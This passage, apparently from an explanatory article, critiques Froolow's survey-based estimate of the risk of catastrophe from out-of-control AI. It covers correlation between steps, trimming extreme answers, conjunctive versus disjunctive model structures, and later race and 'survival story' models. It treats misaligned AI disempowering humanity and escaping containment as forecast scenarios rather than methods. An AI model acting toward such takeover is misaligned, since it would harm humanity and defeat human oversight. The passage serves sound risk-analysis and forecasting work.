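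Now suppose that Aida and Bjorn have the same evidence and differ only in temperament, so she marks every probability down and he marks every one up. If the true probability of each step is midway between their estimates, at 54.5%, the correct total is 2.6%. Mixing gives this total if the analyst takes the simple mean, while averaging their totals gives 47%, which is far too high. But mixing can't correct an error that everyone shares, because every answer the computer might draw contains it.

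Mixing is also attractive in practice because it gives a much smoother distribution. Forty-two people provide at most 42 totals, but their answers can be recombined in about 5.5 billion ways. However, those combinations contain no new evidence about whether the steps are correlated.

The survey data don't show which kind of correlation is present, because the survey collected numbers but not the reasons for them. Real respondents probably had some of each, in which case the best estimate lies between the two rows of the table. Froolow thought 0.4% summarised the Aida and Bjorn case better than 47%, because averaging the totals treats Aida's one in a million as if it were about 1%. That does misrepresent Aida's opinion, but it hardly matters for a bet. Someone who gives Bjorn an even chance of being right faces a risk of about 47% whether Aida's figure is one in a million or one in a hundred.

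### Merging steps and trimming answers

Froolow also defended independence with a shortened model from *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. It merged steps that might be inseparable, leaving four. For example, if disempowering humanity is almost bound to be an existential catastrophe, there is no point in sampling the two separately. Likewise, any real-world use of AGI might automatically give it access to powerful resources. Merging the steps barely changed the geometric mean of odds, but it made very low-risk worlds somewhat less common because six low draws in a row were no longer possible.

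There is a good reason to merge steps that depend on each other. *What are the odds?* (2025) raises a similar concern about models in which several layers of safety must all fail for an accident to happen. If some layers depend on others, a model that counts four layers may effectively have only two. If each layer has a 50% chance of failure, four independent layers all fail about 6% of the time, while two both fail 25% of the time.

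But Froolow's shortened model is a weak test of independence. It merged two steps by multiplying each respondent's answers to them, which preserved any correlation between those answers, but it did this for only two of the 15 pairs of steps. Neither pair included alignment, where Froolow had found most of the correlation. One included the incentive to build AGI, on which nearly everyone gave a high answer, so there was little variation to correlate. The geometric mean of odds also responds so weakly to correlation that it would probably have stayed about the same even if the merged steps had been closely linked.

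The essay's other checks also mixed the answers. One used only the self-described experts, and another used figures from Carlsmith and his reviewers, adjusted to match the Future Fund's estimate. In both, about 35% to 40% of simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, down from about half in the main analysis. In a third check, Froolow varied Carlsmith's own figures by no more than 1% and got almost exactly Carlsmith's result. This confirms that the wide spread of answers produces the skew, not the spreadsheet itself. The third check can't test the effect of correlation, because the covariance is close to zero whenever the answers hardly vary.

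A commenter's question about extreme answers led to the check that changed the estimate most. Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, had recently estimated the risk of nuclear war by discarding the highest and lowest of seven forecasts for each component and averaging the rest. The commenter thought Froolow had more reason to do this than Samotsvety, because an open survey could include people who had thought little about AI risk or weren't used to giving probabilities. Synthetic sampling might also magnify their influence. Someone with extreme answers on three steps has only one total, but mixing can put those answers into three times as many simulated totals.

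Froolow dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question, about four at each end. The geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to roughly 7%, and the worlds with extremely low risk largely disappeared. Only the question about containing a hostile AGI still had answers spanning an order of magnitude, which left little of the spread that the essay's mechanism depends on. Froolow thanked the commenter for finding an important limitation the essay had overlooked.

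Trimming both ends equally was almost certain to raise the estimate, because low answers move a product far more than high ones. Trimming is justified only if the extreme answers are less reliable than the rest. Froolow doubted this and compared the survey with trials of cancer drugs. A trial may find that a drug works 50% better than its rivals and still be unable to rule out that it works no better at all. Froolow thought it would be radical to claim that people know more about nearly every step to AI catastrophe than a trial reveals about one drug. Sevilla preferred to move extreme forecasts in to the 5th and 95th percentiles instead of discarding them.

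Even so, removing about four answers from each end of each question more than quadruples the estimate, to 7%, so the estimate depends heavily on a few people. That 7% is more than twice the 3% threshold, using Froolow's own preferred average. Trimming didn't test independence, because the computer still mixed different respondents' remaining answers. Froolow didn't report the trimmed estimate with each respondent's answers kept together.

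## The objection to a conjunctive model, Froolow's replies and later models, 2022 to 2026

Froolow's checks changed the sample, the averages and the treatment of correlation, but each still multiplied the probabilities of steps that must all happen before a catastrophe. Erik Jenner objected to that structure in a comment on the essay and argued that using a survey makes its effect worse.

Jenner thought a conjunctive model can give reasonable results if one person who knows about the multiple-stage fallacy thinks for a long time about each probability. In a survey, a sizable fraction of people will probably answer close to 50% because anything else feels overconfident. Others won't condition enough on the earlier steps, even when told to. With Froolow's method, a few answers that are too low then pull the whole result down. Jenner guessed that the same survey run on Soares's model, where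 survival has many requirements, would give a far higher risk. He said this would be "just as bad", since it would probably be an overestimate.

The simple means of the survey answers multiplied to 9.74%, about what six answers of 68% would give. The typical respondent therefore did not drift to 50%, as the objection suggests, and it is a coincidence that six answers of 50% multiply to Froolow's headline estimate of 1.6%. The complaint about low answers fits the survey better, since dropping the most extreme answers raised the estimate to about 7%. It is harder to tell from the numbers whether respondents conditioned too little.

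Another commenter ran a simulation that multiplied six numbers, each drawn at random between 10% and 90%, and repeated this thousands of times. The products averaged about 1.6%. Froolow liked this illustration of the mechanism and wished the essay had included something similar. The simulation also illustrates Jenner's complaint, because it gives a low risk without using any information about AI.

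### Reversing the model

The model's structure changes the result in the earlier example of two steps, each answered 10% by half the respondents and 90% by the rest. If catastrophe needs both steps, the four equally likely products (1%, 9%, 9% and 81%) are the risks. If the same answers are for two conditions that survival needs, the products are the chances of survival, and the risks are 99%, 91%, 91% and 19%.

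| Risk of catastrophe | Catastrophe needs both steps | Survival needs both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Simple mean | 25% | 75% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Most common result | 9% | 91% |

The simple mean moves by 50 points and the geometric mean of odds by 75, so Froolow's preferred average exaggerates whatever the structure already favours. That average treats a probability and its complement symmetrically, but this does not prevent the exaggeration because the probabilities are multiplied before the average is taken. If Froolow had asked about six requirements for survival and received the same answers, the method would have put the risk at 98.4%, and about half the simulated worlds would have had a risk above 97%.

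The two models make different claims about the world. Rewording Carlsmith's model to ask for the chance that at least one step fails does not change the total. Soares instead claimed that no single piece of good luck is enough to save humanity, and only evidence about AI can decide whether he was right. Froolow partly anticipated this objection, warning in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that its results hold only "under quite specific structural assumptions", though its headline claims omit this condition.

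### Which of Carlsmith's steps are required

Many disasters are neither purely conjunctive nor purely disjunctive. The EA Forum's reference entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives the example of a disaster that happens if two conditions hold together or if a third holds alone. So to show that Carlsmith's model is wrong, a critic has to say which of its steps are not necessary for a catastrophe.

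One commenter went through them in order and accepted the first, since there can be no risk from advanced AI if nobody can build it. The commenter argued that strong incentives are not required, because people would sooner or later build such systems out of curiosity or to understand the brain. Some scientists already do recklessly dangerous experiments on viruses without much to gain. Alignment does not have to be hard either, because even if a safe method exists, somebody will try a different one to see what happens.

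The commenter accepted that the remaining steps were required, but thought several conditions would have to hold to avoid them. To prevent damage from growing into disempowerment, the world would need either one dominant AI or extreme resilience to destructive actors. For disempowerment to turn out well, that dominant AI would need good values and would have to pass them on to its successors without drift over vast stretches of time.

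A writer on LessWrong sorted the steps in much the same way and added a route through competition. If a safe system costs only slightly more to run, alignment is easy in Carlsmith's sense, yet the companies that pay the difference could gradually lose to those that don't. The writer also listed an AI-assisted dictatorship and a premature choice of permanent values. A reply objected that these are not failures of alignment, and the dictatorship falls outside the Future Fund's question, which excluded misuse.

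These objections matter more for Carlsmith's estimate than for Froolow's. Setting the incentive and alignment steps to 100% raises Carlsmith's total from 5% to 16%, but raises the product of Froolow's survey averages only from 18.7% to 26.4%, because most respondents already thought both steps likely. These increases are probably too large, since the estimates for the later steps assume that alignment is hard. If the combined probability of the later steps were half as great when alignment is easy, the survey figure would be about 23%.

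The argument that several things must go right to avoid disempowerment doesn't affect the structure of Carlsmith's model. If two independent events must both happen, each with a 50% chance, the probability of disempowerment is 75%, and a careful forecaster can enter that figure in the model. A hurried respondent might consider only one of the events and answer 50%.

Froolow himself lists a more serious structural weakness, which is that the model includes only one AGI. The survey average implies a 43% chance of containing a hostile one. If humanity had to contain three, with independent results, the chance of containing them all would be 8%, and the product of the survey averages would rise from 18.7% to about 30%. Froolow thought that forecasters implicitly have in mind whichever AGI comes closest to causing a catastrophe. If so, their answers already allow for repeated attempts, but the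 survey had no question about this.

### Froolow's replies

Froolow replied that "conjunctive" and "disjunctive" are not ordinary terms in statistical modelling. In Froolow's view, a model should multiply or add probabilities depending on how the world works, and people should judge it by how well it matches the world. Froolow's example of good practice was Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR), a project to map how the main questions about advanced AI depend on each other. Froolow thought Soares had given a strong philosophical argument but no model that anyone could put numbers into, and said that those who think the risk is disjunctive should publish their own model instead of calling conjunctive models biased.

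This request was reasonable but hard to meet. As another commenter pointed out, the routes to catastrophe overlap, so they are not independent, and it is difficult to estimate the probability of each one given that the others fail. But the lack of published alternatives is weak evidence for Carlsmith's structure. Jenner wondered whether people with disjunctive views seldom set out steps with probabilities, in which case Froolow's search was likely to find conjunctive models whichever structure was correct.

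Jenner proposed building several models, asking people how much weight each deserves, analysing them separately and averaging the results. He was not enthusiastic even about this, but it would at least reflect the disagreement. The average would depend heavily on the weights. Giving 10% of the weight to a model with a 90% risk, and the rest to Froolow's, raises the estimate from 1.6% to about 10%.

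Froolow also argued that a mixed model would still skew towards low-risk worlds, as long as some steps had to happen together. The commenter who sorted Carlsmith's steps had accepted that about four did, so Froolow thought the two agreed on the main finding.

Whether the skew remains depends on the other routes to catastrophe. Suppose the two-step example also had a third event that was enough for catastrophe by itself, again given a probability of either 10% or 90%. Of the eight equally likely combinations, three would have a risk below 20% and five would have a risk above 80%, so the skew would reverse. A much less likely route would leave most of the skew in place but could still make Froolow's main claim false. If every simulated world had an additional, independent 3% risk of losing control of AI in some way outside the six steps, none could have a total risk below 3%.

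Jenner called three statements misleading: that 1.6% was the best estimate, that the true risk was almost an order of magnitude below what most experts believed, and that we more likely than not live in a world with a risk under 3%. Froolow agreed that the last two were too broad and limited them to catastrophes from out-of-control AI. Froolow also granted that the chance of some disaster from AI is substantially higher than 1.6%, but thought that a more disjunctive model might even lower the estimate for the particular kind the Future Fund had asked about, for example by giving deliberate misuse a higher probability.

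The correction did not answer the objection. Jenner had been talking only about takeover by misaligned AI from the start, and he replied that the two of them therefore disagreed significantly about how likely such a takeover was. He ended his part in the discussion by saying that specific arguments about what will happen would persuade him more than models based on surveys.

### The race model of 2023

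Froolow's second essay, written for Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest, is about model structure. Froolow praises Soares for noticing that catastrophe in Carlsmith's model requires every one of a set of conditions to hold, and regrets only that Soares gave no probabilities. Froolow then examines a different assumption, that the order of events doesn't matter.

Froolow compared Carlsmith's model to a hurdles race with one runner, who either clears every hurdle or is out. The new model adds competitors to the race. An out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe only if it does so before researchers solve alignment and before something else ruins humanity, such as a pandemic, a permanent totalitarian government or the deliberate misuse of AI.

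Respondents to the 2022 survey also gave dates. Their median date for catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on the form of the question, and their median date for solving alignment was 2060. A model that uses only the medians therefore always puts the solution slightly too late, although about a fifth of respondents expected it to come first. Froolow held the probability of each step at its mean and ran the model thousands of times, drawing the dates at random from the answers. The risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe fell from 9.8% to 6.7%. (One sentence of the essay mistakenly calls this an increase.) Moving the invention of AGI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk.

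The starting figure of 9.8% is close to the first essay's simple mean of 9.65%, as expected when each step stays at its mean. The calculation does not use the 1.6% figure.

The race changes the model in the wrong direction to answer Soares. It keeps all the hurdles in front of the AI and adds rivals that can finish first, so the estimate could only fall or stay the same, whatever the survey contained. Soares was worried about additional ways for things to go wrong. To represent them, the model would need several AI runners, or hurdles in front of the people trying to solve alignment. Froolow's alignment runner mostly just needs time, except in simulations where a respondent gave no date and Froolow treated a solution as impossible. Once that runner finishes, the risk from out-of-control AI drops to zero. The model leaves out Soares's requirement that organisations recognise a real solution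 under pressure and use it.

The reduction in AI risk also overstates the reduction in overall risk, because a good deal of the probability moved to nuclear war, totalitarianism and other disasters. And the model may count some ways of avoiding an AI catastrophe twice. A respondent who thought alignment research would probably succeed in time may already have given a lower chance of disempowerment for that reason.

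Froolow presented the race as an example of how one overlooked assumption can change an estimate by a third, not as a rebuttal of Soares. Froolow also predicted that an expert could easily find an effect twice as large. This supports Jenner's view that the first essay should have given far more weight to uncertainty about structure.

The first essay won one of the contest's two third prizes, worth $25,000, from a field of 135 submissions, while the second is not among the six winners that Schukraft listed. This is weak evidence of which essay the judges preferred, because entrants could submit several pieces but win only once, according to the EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. The prize also did not settle the dispute over the method, since Schukraft wrote that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries and sometimes liked a crisp case for a conclusion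 they rejected.

### Models that start from survival

Froolow had expected MTAIR to resolve most of these structural questions, but by the time of the second essay, after the collapse of FTX, it seemed defunct to Froolow. A later model does start from humanity's destruction and assign probabilities to the ways of avoiding it. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) examines an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if one of four "survival stories" comes true. Technical limits could stop AI from becoming powerful enough, or a cultural change could lead humanity to ban it. If AI does become extremely powerful, the systems could be aligned, or safety measures could contain them.

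The calculation multiplies the probability that the first story fails by the probability that the second fails given that the first has failed, and so on through all four. Despite its starting point, this is a conjunctive model, because catastrophe happens only if every story fails. The risk is about 6% if each story has a 50% chance of failing, and 41% if each has an 80% chance. Every further story lowers the total, whereas every further condition in Soares's model raises it, so Cappelen and colleagues did not supply the numerical version of his argument that Froolow had asked for.

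Commentaries in the journal *Philosophy of AI* disagree about whether the method overestimates or underestimates the risk. According to one, the four stories may not cover every way of surviving, which would make the estimate too high. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that reaching one of the four may not be enough to survive. The model assumes that humanity is safe if technical limits hold AI back. But many weaker AI systems could gradually make economies, governments and armies fragile until a shock brings them down, much as banks ran down their cash reserves before the financial crisis. These institutions can look robust until they reach a tipping point, so there may be no early accident to prompt a ban.

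Vredenburgh's objection restores some of Soares's structure, since survival then needs more than one thing to go right. If each story has a 50% chance of failing, and humanity still faces a 10% risk after one succeeds, the estimated total risk rises from about 6% to 16%.

On LessWrong, a commenter compared Carlsmith's approach with an argument that catastrophe is inevitable unless one of several things happens. The commenter claimed that greater uncertainty about the inputs lowers both the mean and the median risk in a conjunctive model, and raises both when survival has many requirements. For independent steps, the claim is right about the median but wrong about the simple mean. In the two-step example, replacing a fixed 50% at each step with an even chance of 10% or 90% lowers the median from 25% to 9% but leaves the simple mean at 25%. If both steps share the same uncertainty, the simple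 mean rises.
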